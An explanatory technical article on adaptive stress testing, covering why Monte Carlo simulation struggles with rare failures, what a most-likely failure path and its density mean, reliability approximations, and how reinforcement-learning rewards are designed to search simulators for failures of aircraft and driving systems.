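# Adaptive stress testing: finding the most likely path to a rare failure

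## Why ordinary simulation rarely meets a rare failure

Adaptive stress testing (AST) is a method for finding how a system is most likely to fail when failures are very rare. An engineer puts the system into a simulator and lets a learning algorithm choose what happens around it, such as gusts, sensor errors and the moves of other drivers. The algorithm uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The reward favors sequences of events that end in failure and, among those, the most probable ones. *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2025) lists uses in software that keeps aircraft from colliding, cars that must avoid pedestrians, flight management systems and the automatic taxiing of aircraft.

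The obvious alternative to adaptive stress testing is Monte Carlo simulation, which means running many random simulations and counting how often the system fails. This works well for a failure that happens once in a thousand runs, but if the failure happens once in a billion runs, the system will work in almost every simulation.

### The test setting

The *system under test* is the controller, vehicle, software or model whose failures the tester wants to find. The simulator also runs an *environment*, which is everything the system has to cope with. Time advances in steps, and each step brings a *disturbance*, such as a gust, an error in a sensor reading or a sudden turn by another driver. The *disturbance model* is the probability distribution that the tester assumes for these disturbances, based on recorded data or expert judgment. One simulated run produces a *path*, which is the sequence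 of disturbances together with the states they lead to. The *failure set* is the set of states that count as failures.

When testing software that warns pilots away from nearby aircraft, the disturbances might be wind, sensor noise and the pilots' control inputs. A common failure set is the near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) uses it as an example of a safety property that a tester can define exactly.

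This setting usually comes with two assumptions. The first is that all the chance in a run comes from the disturbances, so the same starting state and disturbances always give the same path. The second is that the system under test is a black box, which means the tester can run it and observe its behavior but does not analyze its internals. Formal verification, which reasons mathematically about a model of the system, can prove that no failure exists, which black-box testing normally cannot do. But formal verification has to cover every possible execution and is hard to apply to large systems, which is why testers treat the system as a black box. Corso and colleagues give the example of neural networks, where small ones can be formally verified but those with millions or billions of parameters generally cannot.

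In this setting, Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks. Here x is a sequence of disturbances, L(x) is its likelihood under the disturbance model, and F is the failure set.

- Falsification: find any x whose path ends in F.
- Most-likely-failure analysis: among all the x whose paths end in F, find the one with the largest L(x).
- Failure probability estimation: find p, the chance that a run drawn from the disturbance model ends in F.

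Falsification can reveal a flaw that nobody suspected, but if the tester doesn't penalize improbable disturbances, it can also return a failure that teaches the designers nothing, since a violent enough gust will bring down almost any aircraft. Searching for the most likely failure avoids this problem. Neither method gives the failure probability p, though, which is the number that matters for acceptance and certification.

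Monte Carlo simulation can do all of this at once, without any knowledge of the system, provided that some runs fail. Each failed run is a counterexample, the most likely of them is a candidate for the most likely failure, and the fraction of runs that fail estimates p.

### What counting failures costs

If a tester draws n independent runs from the disturbance model and k of them fail, the Monte Carlo estimate of the failure probability is k/n.

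To see how far off it is likely to be, treat each run as a toss of a very lopsided coin that comes up "failure" with probability p. A single toss, scored 1 for failure and 0 otherwise, has variance p(1 − p). The average of n independent tosses has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical size of the miss, and dividing by p turns it into a fraction of the thing the tester is trying to measure:

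relative error = √((1 − p)/(np))

When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so the relative error is about one over the square root of np, the expected number of failures. Successful runs barely affect the relative error, but they still have to be simulated. For a relative error of 10%, the tester needs about 100 failures, which takes about 100/p runs.

The number of runs the formula requires rises as the failure gets rarer, but it does not depend on how complicated the system is. For a given p, it is the same whether a run involves five random numbers or five million. Lipkis and Agogino write that Monte Carlo deteriorates with more dimensions and longer time horizons. That seems fair as a description of practice, since longer runs take more computing time and the interesting failures of complex systems tend to need several unlikely things to happen together.

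Often the tester sees no failures at all. The estimate is then zero, which is useless as an estimate, but a clean record still puts a ceiling on p. If the failure probability is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is nearly −p, so the solution is

p ≈ 3/n

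By the rule of three, n runs without a failure give 95% confidence that p, the probability of failure per run, is below about 3/n. The 95% means that if p were 3/n or more, n runs would produce no failures at most about one time in twenty. The true value of p may be far below 3/n. A system that fails on average once in a hundred million runs will probably complete ten million without a failure, and a system that never fails certainly will. After ten million runs without a failure, the upper bound for either system is about 3 in ten million.

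### An aircraft in random gusts

Lipkis and Agogino use a toy problem small enough to solve exactly. A small unmanned aircraft has to cover 50 m at 10 m per second while staying above a certain altitude. A random gust changes its altitude once a second, for five steps in total. The changes are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1 m. The control system has broken down and corrects nothing. The run is a failure if the aircraft ends up 15 m or more too low.

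The sum of five independent normal changes is again normal, with variance 5 and so a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24 m. A drop of 15 m is therefore 6.7 standard deviations. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution,

p = 1 − Φ(15/√5) ≈ 9.85 × 10⁻¹²

or about one run in a hundred billion. (This counts only the final altitude. An aircraft that sinks below the limit and is back above it by the fifth step does not count as a failure, but such runs are so much rarer still that including them would raise p by less than half a percent.)

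This aircraft fails only if the gusts keep pushing it down, by 3 m per step on average. Although that is obvious from the description, Monte Carlo simulation has almost no chance of showing it. In ten million runs, the lowest aircraft will typically finish between 11 and 12 m down, more than 3 m short of failure. The table shows how long it would take to do better, on the generous assumption that one run takes a millisecond.

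| Runs | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁷ | under 3 hours | almost certainly no failure; p below 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10¹¹ | about 3 years | one failure, on average |
| 3 × 10¹¹ | about 10 years | a 95% chance of at least one failure |
| 10¹³ | about 320 years | p to within a relative error of 10% |

The ceiling in the top row is correct, but it is about 30,000 times the true value. The estimate k/n is worse, because it is zero with probability 0.9999 and far too high otherwise. If the tester does see a failure, k/n is at least 10⁻⁷, which is at least ten thousand times the true value. These errors cancel on average over repeated experiments, so the estimator is unbiased, but no single experiment of this size can give an estimate close to the true value.

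Monte Carlo runs are independent, so they can be split across many processors. A thousand processors would cut the 320 years to about four months, which might be tolerable for this toy example. But a realistic simulator is slower, and if each run takes a second, the same thousand processors would need about 320 years.

In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) used brute-force simulation to collect a reference sample of real failures against which to judge another method. The system under test was a simulated car crossing a four-way intersection while a second car approached. The disturbances were errors in the first car's readings of the second car's position and velocity, and a failure was a collision. When the second car came from the south, they needed 707.2 million runs to collect 1,028 collisions, a rate of 1.45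 × 10⁻⁶. When it came from the north, 2.5 million runs produced 1,892 collisions. Simulating all four directions took three weeks on a dedicated computer cluster.

By the formula above, 1,028 failures give an estimate of the failure rate with a relative error of about 3%. But Wang and colleagues chose a sensor noise level that would make the car fail reasonably often. The toy aircraft's failure is about 150,000 times rarer than the rarest failure in their study. Collecting a thousand failures that rare would take several thousand years with the same cluster and simulator.

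Testers who cannot wait that long usually simulate more of the conditions they expect to cause failures. If they suspect that the system is weak in crosswinds, for example, they simulate a lot of crosswind. Lipkis and Agogino call this common practice and warn that it finds the failures somebody already had in mind and can miss the rest. It also makes k/n a biased estimate of p, unless the tester reweights the runs to correct for the changed odds, as in importance sampling.

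### Proving safety by driving

The same arithmetic applies to road testing, with miles in place of runs. The best-known example is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report in which Kalra and Paddock asked how much test driving on public roads would be enough to show that automated cars were safe. Their benchmark was the American death rate in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In effect, they treated each mile as a run with p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸.

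To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a single death, according to Kalra and Paddock. This follows from the rule of three, which gives a distance of 3/p for a death rate of p per mile. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. This is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. To measure the rate to within 20%, again at 95% confidence, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 deaths had occurred, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. (This criterion is nearly the same as a relative error of 10%, because a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side, so the 96 failures here are close to the 100 above.) Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of the test succeeding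 if they really were, would take 11 billion miles.

Google's fleet had by then driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety, at least for deaths and injuries. Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers, but measuring a rate like that to within 20% would still take 125 million miles, or 5.7 years with the imagined fleet. They thought a statistical comparison with human drivers might be possible only for crashes in general, and even that might take years.

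Ten years later, driverless cars have covered enough miles to estimate how often they are in injury crashes. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in and around five American cities, released its latest safety figures in September. According to its data page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas, a difference of 841 crashes. Those two figures imply roughly 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. With a count of 180, the random error in the rate is about 7% or 8%, which doesn't include any error from the choice of human benchmark.

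A difference that large was already visible after 7.14 million miles. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for the driverless cars over that distance, against 2.80 for human drivers. These analyses are the company's own, but a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate. It covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

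Crash counts fall quickly as severity increases. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that seriously injure or kill someone, a reduction of 55, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. This is strong evidence that the rate is lower than the human one, but it is a poor measurement of the rate because a count of three has a relative error of nearly 60%.

Waymo publishes no comparison for deaths alone, explaining that it has not yet driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference. The American death rate in 2025 was 1.10 per 100 million miles, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). At that rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet with no deaths over that distance would only just have shown that it was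 no worse than the national average. That average is also a rough yardstick, since it includes freeways and Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. Measuring such a death rate to within 20% would take more than thirty times the miles Waymo has driven. If the cars are much safer than human drivers, it would take even more miles, because deaths would be rarer.

More driving would not remove two further limits on what the mileage can show. First, the formulas assume a fixed p, but a car's software keeps changing. Waymo pools the miles from all its software and hardware versions because splitting them up would leave too few for each, so the result is an average over cars that have since changed. Second, Kalra and Paddock had asked what a developer could demonstrate before release, and the 271 million miles came too late to answer that because they were driven in commercial passenger service.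 Waymo treats them as a check after the fact and decides by other means whether a new version is ready for the road.

Kalra and Paddock listed several alternatives to road testing, including simulation, mathematical modeling, tests of chosen scenarios and "accelerated testing". In reliability engineering, accelerated testing usually means exposing physical parts to more heat or load than in normal use so that they break sooner, whereas AST searches through a simulator. Simulation removes the need for a fleet and fuel, as well as the risk of injuring people. But if the tester draws runs at random from the disturbance model, an estimate of the failure probability p that is good to 10% still takes 100/p runs.

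## What the most likely failure path is and what its likelihood means

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure path, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define as the solution to a maximization problem. Let x_t be the disturbance at step t and s_t the state of the simulator just before it. The disturbance model gives each possible disturbance a density p(x_t | s_t), which may depend on the state, since the air near the ground may be rougher than the air higher up. Among all the paths from a given starting state s₁ that end in the failure set, the most likely failure path is the one with the largest value of

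p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × … × p(x_T | s_T)

where T is the number of steps until the run ends. This product is the path's likelihood. Multiplying the densities assumes that the disturbances at different steps are independent, except for any influence that passes through the state. The system under test contributes no factor to the product, but its behavior determines which disturbances lead to failure.

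*Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) describes the task as maximizing a fairly simple function under a constraint that can be arbitrarily complicated. The disturbances that cause failure may even form several separate regions. Classical optimization may not handle such a constraint, so AST uses reinforcement learning to search.

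### The best path for the drifting aircraft

For the aircraft in random gusts, pencil and paper are enough. Let d₁ to d₅ be the altitude lost at each step in meters, with negative values for a climb. Each has a standard normal distribution, so the likelihood of a path is

L = (2π)^(−5/2) × exp(−(d₁² + … + d₅²)/2)

and the best path is the failing one with the smallest sum of squares. If D is the total drop, the sum of squares splits into two parts:

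d₁² + … + d₅² = D²/5 + (d₁ − D/5)² + … + (d₅ − D/5)²

A failure needs D to be at least 15, so the first part is smallest when D is exactly 15. The remaining terms vanish when all five drops are equal. The best path therefore loses 3 m at every step, and its sum of squares is 45. Less even paths, and paths that fall further than they have to, are less likely:

| Drop at each step (m) | Sum of squares | Density relative to the best path |
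|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 45 | 1 |
| 4, 4, 3, 2, 2 | 49 | 0.14 |
| 3.2, 3.2, 3.2, 3.2, 3.2 | 51.2 | 0.045 |
| 5, 5, 5, 0, 0 | 75 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 15, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 225 | 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |

The most likely path to a rare failure often only just fails. *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling* (Biondini, 2015) gives an example in which the most likely way to get at least 85 heads in 100 coin tosses is to get exactly 85.

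The loss splits evenly here because the aircraft's five gusts are equally variable. In general, each gust's share of the loss on the most likely path is proportional to its variance. If the third gust had a standard deviation of 2 m and the others 1 m, the most likely path would lose 7.5 m at the third step and a little under 2 m at each of the others. A designer could see from such a path which disturbance the system is most exposed to.

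The most likely failure path is also the peak of the failure distribution, which is the disturbance model restricted to the runs that fail and rescaled to total one. This distribution has density L(x)/p at a failing path x and zero elsewhere. Since p is the same for every path, dividing by it does not change which failing path has the highest density. Lipkis and Agogino derive this result from Bayes' theorem. The result matters for estimating p because the failure distribution is ideal for importance sampling, as Beck and Zuev (2015) explain in *Rare Event Simulation*.

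The most likely failure path can differ from a typical failure, though. In runs where the aircraft fails, the total drop averages 15.3 m, and the individual drops average around 3 m with a standard deviation of about 0.9 m. The median failing run has about 7% of the most likely path's density. AST does not reproduce this variety. According to Lipkis and Agogino, with enough training, its highest-scoring failures are all minor variations of the optimum.

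### A density is not a probability

The likelihood of the aircraft's best path is not a probability, because its value depends on the units used to measure the gusts. It is 1.7 × 10⁻¹² in meters, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ in feet, and about 1,700 in kilometers, whereas a probability cannot exceed 1. The true failure probability is 9.85 × 10⁻¹² whatever the units, so the value in meters is within a factor of six of it only by coincidence.

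The likelihood depends on the unit because it is a probability density. A gust can take infinitely many values, so any exact sequence of gusts has zero probability, and only a range of sequences has a positive one. The density is the probability per unit of volume around the path. For five gusts, this volume has five dimensions, so the density is per m⁵. To get a probability, the tester multiplies the density by a volume. For example, the chance that every drop is within 1 cm of 3 m is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹² × 0.02⁵, or 5.5 × 10⁻²¹. The same calculation in feet gives the same probability.

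With disturbances that take only separate values, such as coin tosses, each path does have a probability. It is still not the failure probability. In Biondini's example, any particular sequence of 100 tosses has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or 7.9 × 10⁻³¹. About 3 × 10¹⁷ of these sequences have at least 85 heads, so the chance of getting one of them is 2.4 × 10⁻¹³. (All the sequences are equally likely here, so there is no single most likely failure path.)

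The failure probability can also change while the best path and its likelihood stay the same. Suppose ending up 15 m too high also counts as a failure. The path that loses 3 m at every step is still as likely as any other failure, but p has doubled.

### Comparing two densities

Researchers disagree about whether these densities are worth reporting. Lee and colleagues reported a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one of the aircraft encounters they found, and wrote that it could serve as "an unnormalized measure of likelihood of occurrence". Lipkis and Agogino objected to this kind of use, arguing that the density is not meaningful "in either absolute or relative terms" and that people can easily misread it as a sign of exceptionally low risk.

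Lipkis and Agogino are right about the absolute value. Apart from the units, a long enough run has a tiny density no matter what happens in it. Under the aircraft's disturbance model, the most likely run is one in perfectly still air, and even that run has a density in meters of only 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ if it lasts 50 steps.

Their claim about relative values seems too strong. The aircraft's best path has 7.4 times the density of the path that loses 4, 4, 3, 2 and 2 m, and this ratio is the same in meters and in feet. So a run is about 7.4 times as likely to stay within a millimeter of the best path at every step as to stay within a millimeter of the other. This is enough to rank individual paths, as long as they have the same start, length and variables.

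The likelihood of a path does not include the probability of its starting state. If two aircraft start in a very unusual position, a collision between them may be rare even when the path from there has a high density.

The length matters because densities for different numbers of steps have different units. Suppose a run ends as soon as the aircraft is 15 m down, so it can also fail after four steps. The best four-step failure loses 3.75 m in each step and has a density of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per m⁴. In meters, this number is about 110 times smaller than the number for the best five-step failure, but in millimeters it is about nine times larger. A search that adds up the log densities until the run ends would therefore return the five-step failure in meters and the four-step failure in millimeters.

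In fact, the aircraft is about 300 times less likely to be 15 m down after four steps than after five. One way to rank the paths sensibly is to divide each disturbance's density by the highest density possible at that step. This removes the units and has the same effect as padding the shorter path with the most likely disturbance, which for this aircraft is no gust. The five-step failure then scores about 280 times as high as the four-step one.

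Which path is most likely depends on the choice of variables, even among paths of equal length. Biondini notes that any continuous random quantity becomes uniform between 0 and 1 if each value is replaced by its percentile, the probability of a smaller value. If the tester records the gusts as percentiles, the aircraft behaves exactly as before, but every path has a density of 1, so there is no longer a most likely failure. Switching from meters to feet doesn't change the ranking of equally long paths, but a nonlinear change of variables can.

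Even a proper comparison covers only small neighborhoods of equal size. Lipkis and Agogino object that the density at one point does not reflect the shape of the failure mode around it, and their objection holds here. Suppose one failure happens only if each of five gusts is within 5 cm of its value on a certain path, and another happens if each is within 10 cm of its value on a second path with a tenth of the density. The second region has 2⁵ = 32 times the volume, so the second failure is about three times as likely. With 50 gusts, the second region would have 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times the volume.

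### When the path gives the failure probability

Structural engineers have used the most likely failure to estimate probabilities since at least the 1970s. Their standard tool is the first-order reliability method, which *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) divides into four steps:

1. Transform all the random inputs into independent standard normal variables.
2. Find the failure point nearest to the origin.
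3. Replace the boundary of the failure set with a flat surface through that point.
4. Calculate the probability of landing beyond the flat surface.

The transformation settles the choice of variables by convention. It also turns the search for the most likely failure into a search for the nearest one. As *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021) explains, the standard normal density is the same in every direction, so the failure with the highest density is the one closest to the origin. Engineers write β for its distance and call it the reliability index. The method's estimate is

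p ≈ Φ(−β)

The aircraft's gusts are already standard normal variables when measured in meters. The nearest failure is the path that loses 3 m five times, at a distance of √45 = 15/√5 ≈ 6.71. The method gives the exact answer, Φ(−6.71) = 9.85 × 10⁻¹².

It is exact because the boundary of the failure set is flat. We can treat the five drops as coordinates of a point in five dimensions, where the aircraft fails if they add up to 15 or more. We can then rotate the axes so that one of them points from the origin straight at the nearest failure. Rotation does not change the standard normal distribution, so the coordinate along this new axis is also a standard normal variable. The aircraft fails when this coordinate reaches 6.71, regardless of the other four. The same reasoning applies to any number of gusts, as long as the boundary is flat.

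When the boundary curves, Φ(−β) is only an approximation. *Optimization under rare chance constraints* (2020) uses the condition that the whole failure set lies on the far side of the flat surface that touches it at the nearest failure. Φ(−β) is then an upper bound on the true probability, because it includes the probability of every failure and perhaps of some successful runs too. If instead the successful runs form a convex region, such as the inside of a ball, everything beyond the flat surface is a failure, so Φ(−β) is a lower bound.

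### Why the nearest failure dominates when noise is small

Large deviations theory, a branch of probability, explains why the region around one point can account for nearly all of a failure probability. Suppose the gusts are weaker, with a standard deviation of σ meters instead of 1. The density of a path is then proportional to exp(−S/(2σ²)), where S is its sum of squares. At σ = 1, the path that loses 4, 4, 3, 2 and 2 m has 14% of the best path's density. At σ = 0.5 it has 0.03%, and at σ = 0.25 a fraction of about 10⁻¹⁴. As the noise shrinks, the failures that do occur concentrate around the best path. The failure paths away from it may fill a much larger volume, but that volume stays fixed while their density relative to the best path's falls exponentially.

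Large deviation theory uses a "rate function" to assign each outcome a value, which is higher for less likely outcomes. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) gives this value as a²/2 for a normal deviation of size a. For several standard normal inputs, it is half the squared distance from the origin, so the failure nearest the origin is the most likely. Reliability engineers call this failure the most probable point, and large-deviations theorists call it the instanton, according to *Reliability-based Topology Optimization using Large Deviation Theory* (2026). If I is the rate function's value at that point, the theory's rough estimate of the failure probability is exp(−I). *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026) applies this estimate to electricity grids.

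For the aircraft, I is 22.5/σ². The exact answer is known, so it is possible to check the estimate:

| Standard deviation of a gust (m) | I | −ln p | exp(−I) divided by p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | 25.3 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 93.5 | 34 |
| 0.25 | 360 | 364.2 | 67 |

As the noise shrinks, the relative error in I as an estimate of −ln p falls from 11% to 4% to 1%, but exp(−I) becomes a worse estimate of p. The large-deviations limit applies to the logarithm of the probability, and a small relative error in a large logarithm can still change p by a large factor.

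To estimate p itself, one needs to know how much of the space around the nearest failure also fails. The second-order reliability method takes this from the curvature of the boundary. Its formula, in the form given by Wang, Katsevich and Tong (2026), in *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events*, becomes for standard normal inputs

p ≈ exp(−β²/2) / (β √(2π det H))

where H is a matrix that compares the curvature of the failure boundary with that of the sphere of radius β around the origin. The determinant of H is 1 for a flat boundary. It is smaller when the boundary bends toward the sphere, so that more of the nearby space fails, and larger when it bends away. For the aircraft with 1 m gusts, the formula gives 1.006 × 10⁻¹¹, about 2% too high.

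All of this assumes that the many less likely failures do not have a higher total probability than the likely ones. *Extreme event quantification in dynamical systems with random components* (2018) states this assumption explicitly. Without it, one has to show that regions of lower likelihood do not "accumulate and eventually dominate the probability".

### Fifty inputs

For example, a system might have 50 independent standard normal inputs and fail when the point they define is more than 10 from the origin. The nearest failure is at β = 10, so the first-order method gives a failure probability of Φ(−10), or about 10⁻²³. The sum of the squared inputs follows a chi-square distribution with 50 degrees of freedom, so the true probability of failure, which is the chance that this sum exceeds 100, is 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. The first-order estimate is too low by a factor of more than 10¹⁸. A million ordinary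 Monte Carlo simulations would produce about 35 failures.

The density is highest at the origin, but almost no runs are near it. A typical run has a sum of squares of about 50, which puts it about 7 from the origin, and the standard deviation of this distance is only about 0.7. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* describes the same effect, in which random points in many dimensions concentrate in a very thin shell far from the origin. Failure at a distance of 10 is about four standard deviations from a typical run. The first-order method counts ten standard deviations because it considers a single direction, in which one particular combination of the inputs would have to reach 10. There are vastly more ways to reach that distance with 50 inputs that are each somewhat larger than usual.

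The first-order estimate can be far too low even when one failure is nearer than all the others. In the example above, every point on the sphere is equally close, and Biondini warns about symmetric cases of this kind. If we change the example slightly, so that the system fails when the first input exceeds 10 or when the distance from the origin exceeds 10.1, the nearest failure is the point where the first input is 10 and all the others are zero. The first-order estimate is still about 10⁻²³, and the true probability is 2 × 10⁻⁵.

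The large-deviations argument applies to this modified system only when the noise is extremely small. Failures in which the first input exceeds 10 become the more likely kind once the standard deviation of every input falls to about a thirteenth of its original value. The failure probability is then below 10⁻³⁶⁰⁰, too small to matter in practice.

Katsevich and Katsevich (2025), in *Asymptotic analysis of rare events in high dimensions*, work out how small the noise has to be. They show that the second-order formula is generally accurate when d² is much smaller than λ, where d is the number of inputs minus one and λ measures how extreme the event is (β² for standard normal inputs). They also construct an example in which the error is of order d²/λ, so the condition cannot be relaxed for all boundaries.

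One of their examples has a boundary for which the second-order formula does not depend on d at all, although the true probability does. The first correction to the formula reduces it by the fraction

(d² + 2d + 24)/(24λ)

At β = 10, this is 2% for five inputs. For 50 inputs it is 105%, which would make the probability negative, so the approximation fails. The approximation can handle more inputs when the boundary is less curved. For a flat boundary, the terms with d² disappear, leaving an error of about 1/λ. For the aircraft that is 1/45, which accounts for its 2% error above.

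This helps explain an apparent disagreement among reliability engineers. Beck and Zuev call the first- and second-order methods inapplicable to systems driven by long sequences of random inputs, because such problems have too many dimensions. But *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* finds that the first-order method may work well in many high-dimensional engineering problems, though it gives no measure of its own accuracy. Both can be right, because a large number of inputs makes these methods inaccurate only for some boundary shapes. In the aircraft example, Φ(−β) would still be exact with 500 gusts.

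Systems tested with AST have many inputs, and the shape of the boundary is usually unknown. Lee and colleagues simulated encounters of up to 50 steps between two aircraft. Each pilot could vary acceleration, climb rate and turn rate at each step, for up to 300 inputs per run. There is little reason to expect a flat boundary when software switches abruptly from one instruction to another.

The distance to the nearest failure, β, gives an upper bound on p for any shape of boundary. No failure is closer than β, so p cannot exceed the probability that a run lands at least that far from the origin. For the aircraft, this bound is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, about 1,500 times the true value. For 50 inputs and β = 10, it is 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, and p equals this bound for the spherical failure set. The distance gives no lower bound, because the failure set might be a tiny region around the nearest point.

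Even the ceiling depends on finding the nearest failure. A search that stops at a more distant one overestimates β and makes the system look safer than it is. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) points out that the usual searches rely on the system getting steadily closer to failure on the way to the nearest failure point. If it doesn't, they may find the wrong point.

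## Searching for the path with reinforcement learning

A little algebra gave the most likely failure path for the drifting aircraft. There is no such formula for real collision avoidance software, so AST has to search for the path in a simulator, one time step at a time. The learning algorithm, or *agent*, picks a disturbance, the simulator advances by one step, and the agent receives a reward and picks again. The controller is the system under test and stays fixed while the agent learns which disturbances in the controller's surroundings lead to failure. Reinforcement learning is more often used to train the controller itself.

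### The search as a Markov decision process

Lee and colleagues describe this search as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of making decisions in sequence. An MDP consists of:

- a set of states
- a set of actions
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and action
- a reward for each state and action
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

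"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's rule for picking actions is its *policy*, and the total reward of a run is its *return*. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the return.

In AST, the state is the simulator's complete state, including both the system under test and its environment, and the action is the disturbance x_t. Because the agent chooses the disturbances, the simulation has no remaining randomness.

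The discount factor γ has to be 1. With a smaller value, an improbable disturbance would be penalized less the later it came, and the search would return a path with stronger gusts toward the end. With γ = 0.9, for example, the best failing path for the aircraft would lose 2.4 m at the first step and 3.7 m at the last, instead of 3 m at each.

### A reward in three parts

The reward depends on whether the run is over and how it ended:

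| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run continues | ln p(x_t given s_t), the log-likelihood of the disturbance |
| The run has ended in failure | R, a constant bonus |
| The run has ended without a failure | −d, where d is the miss distance |

The *miss distance* is a measure, chosen by the tester, of how close a run came to failure. Without it, the agent would get the same reward for all safe runs of equal likelihood. For two aircraft, Lee and colleagues use the straight-line distance at their closest point. This is only a rough guide, because the region that counts as a near mid-air collision (NMAC) is wide and flat. Two aircraft at the same altitude and 510 feet apart are 10 feet from an NMAC, but this measure rates them as farther from failure than two aircraft that pass with 150 feet of vertical separation, which are 50 feet from one.

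The log-likelihood is there because reinforcement learning adds up rewards, while the likelihood of a path is a product. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

ln(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T) = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T

The logarithm is an increasing function, so the path with the largest sum of logs also has the largest product. The return of every failing path includes the same bonus R, so the failing path with the highest return is the most likely one.

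That argument doesn't cover comparisons between failing and safe paths. In the last line of their derivation, Lee and colleagues replace the sum of logs with the product of densities but leave the bonus and the miss distance unchanged. They justify this by saying the logarithm is convex, but it is concave, and neither property would make the step exact. A monotonic function preserves the ranking of the numbers it acts on, but that ranking can change when other terms are added, as the drifting aircraft example shows.

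### How large the bonus has to be

A gust that lowers the aircraft by 3 m has a density of 0.0044, whose log is −5.4. The logs for five such gusts add up to −27.1, so the most likely failure path has a return of −27.1 + R. The table compares this path with runs that lose the same height at every step but lose less than 15 m in total. The miss distance is 15 m minus the total height lost.

| Drop at each step (m) | Sum of log-likelihoods | Miss distance (m) | Return |
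|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.6 | 15 | −19.6 |
| 1 | −7.1 | 10 | −17.1 |
| 2 | −14.6 | 5 | −19.6 |
| 2.9 | −25.6 | 0.5 | −26.1 |
| 3 | −27.1 | none (failure) | −27.1 + R |

The best safe run drifts down by 1 m per step and ends 10 m short of failure. The failing path outscores this run only if the bonus R exceeds 10. With R = 5, the failing path would score −22.1, and a perfect optimizer would return the safe run.

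Using the product instead of the sum changes the solution at R = 5. With the product, the likelihoods are tiny positive numbers, so the failing path scores slightly more than 5, while no safe run scores noticeably above zero. Once R exceeds 10, both objectives have the same solution. The slip therefore does no harm to the method if the bonus is large, and Lee and colleagues require a sufficiently large gap between R and −d.

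The number 10 depends on the units of the miss distance. If the penalty is w points per meter of miss distance, the bonus has to exceed 2.5 × (3 − w)² for w below 3. Without a miss-distance penalty (w = 0), the bonus has to exceed 22.5. If the tester measures the miss distance in feet, the penalty is 3.28 points per meter, and the failing path scores highest even without a bonus.

A bonus above 10 makes failure the best outcome, but it doesn't help the search find a failure, because it has no effect until a run fails. In a run that doesn't fail, a drop of x meters changes the return by wx − x²/2 compared with still air, where w is the penalty per missing meter. This change is largest at x = w. With w = 1, the rewards steer the agent toward drops of 1 m, and a drop of 3 m lowers a safe run's return by 1.5 points. The rewards steer the agent all the way to the failure only if w is at least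 3.

This is a reason to weight the distance heavily. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) does so in two of its three examples. It gives a failure zero reward and subtracts a penalty from every run that ends without one, which only shifts the reward scale. For a simulated cart that balances a pole, the penalty is 10,000 plus 1,000 times a normalized distance to failure. For a car approaching a pedestrian, it is 100,000 plus 10,000 times the distance between them. With such weights, the agent first looks for any failure and then for more likely ones.

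Koren and colleagues also want even a highly unlikely failure to outscore every safe run. No finite bonus can guarantee this when the disturbances are normally distributed, because the log-likelihood has no lower limit. In the aircraft example, a single 15 m downdraft in otherwise still air has a log-likelihood of −117.1, so the bonus would have to exceed 100 for this failure to outscore the harmless drift.

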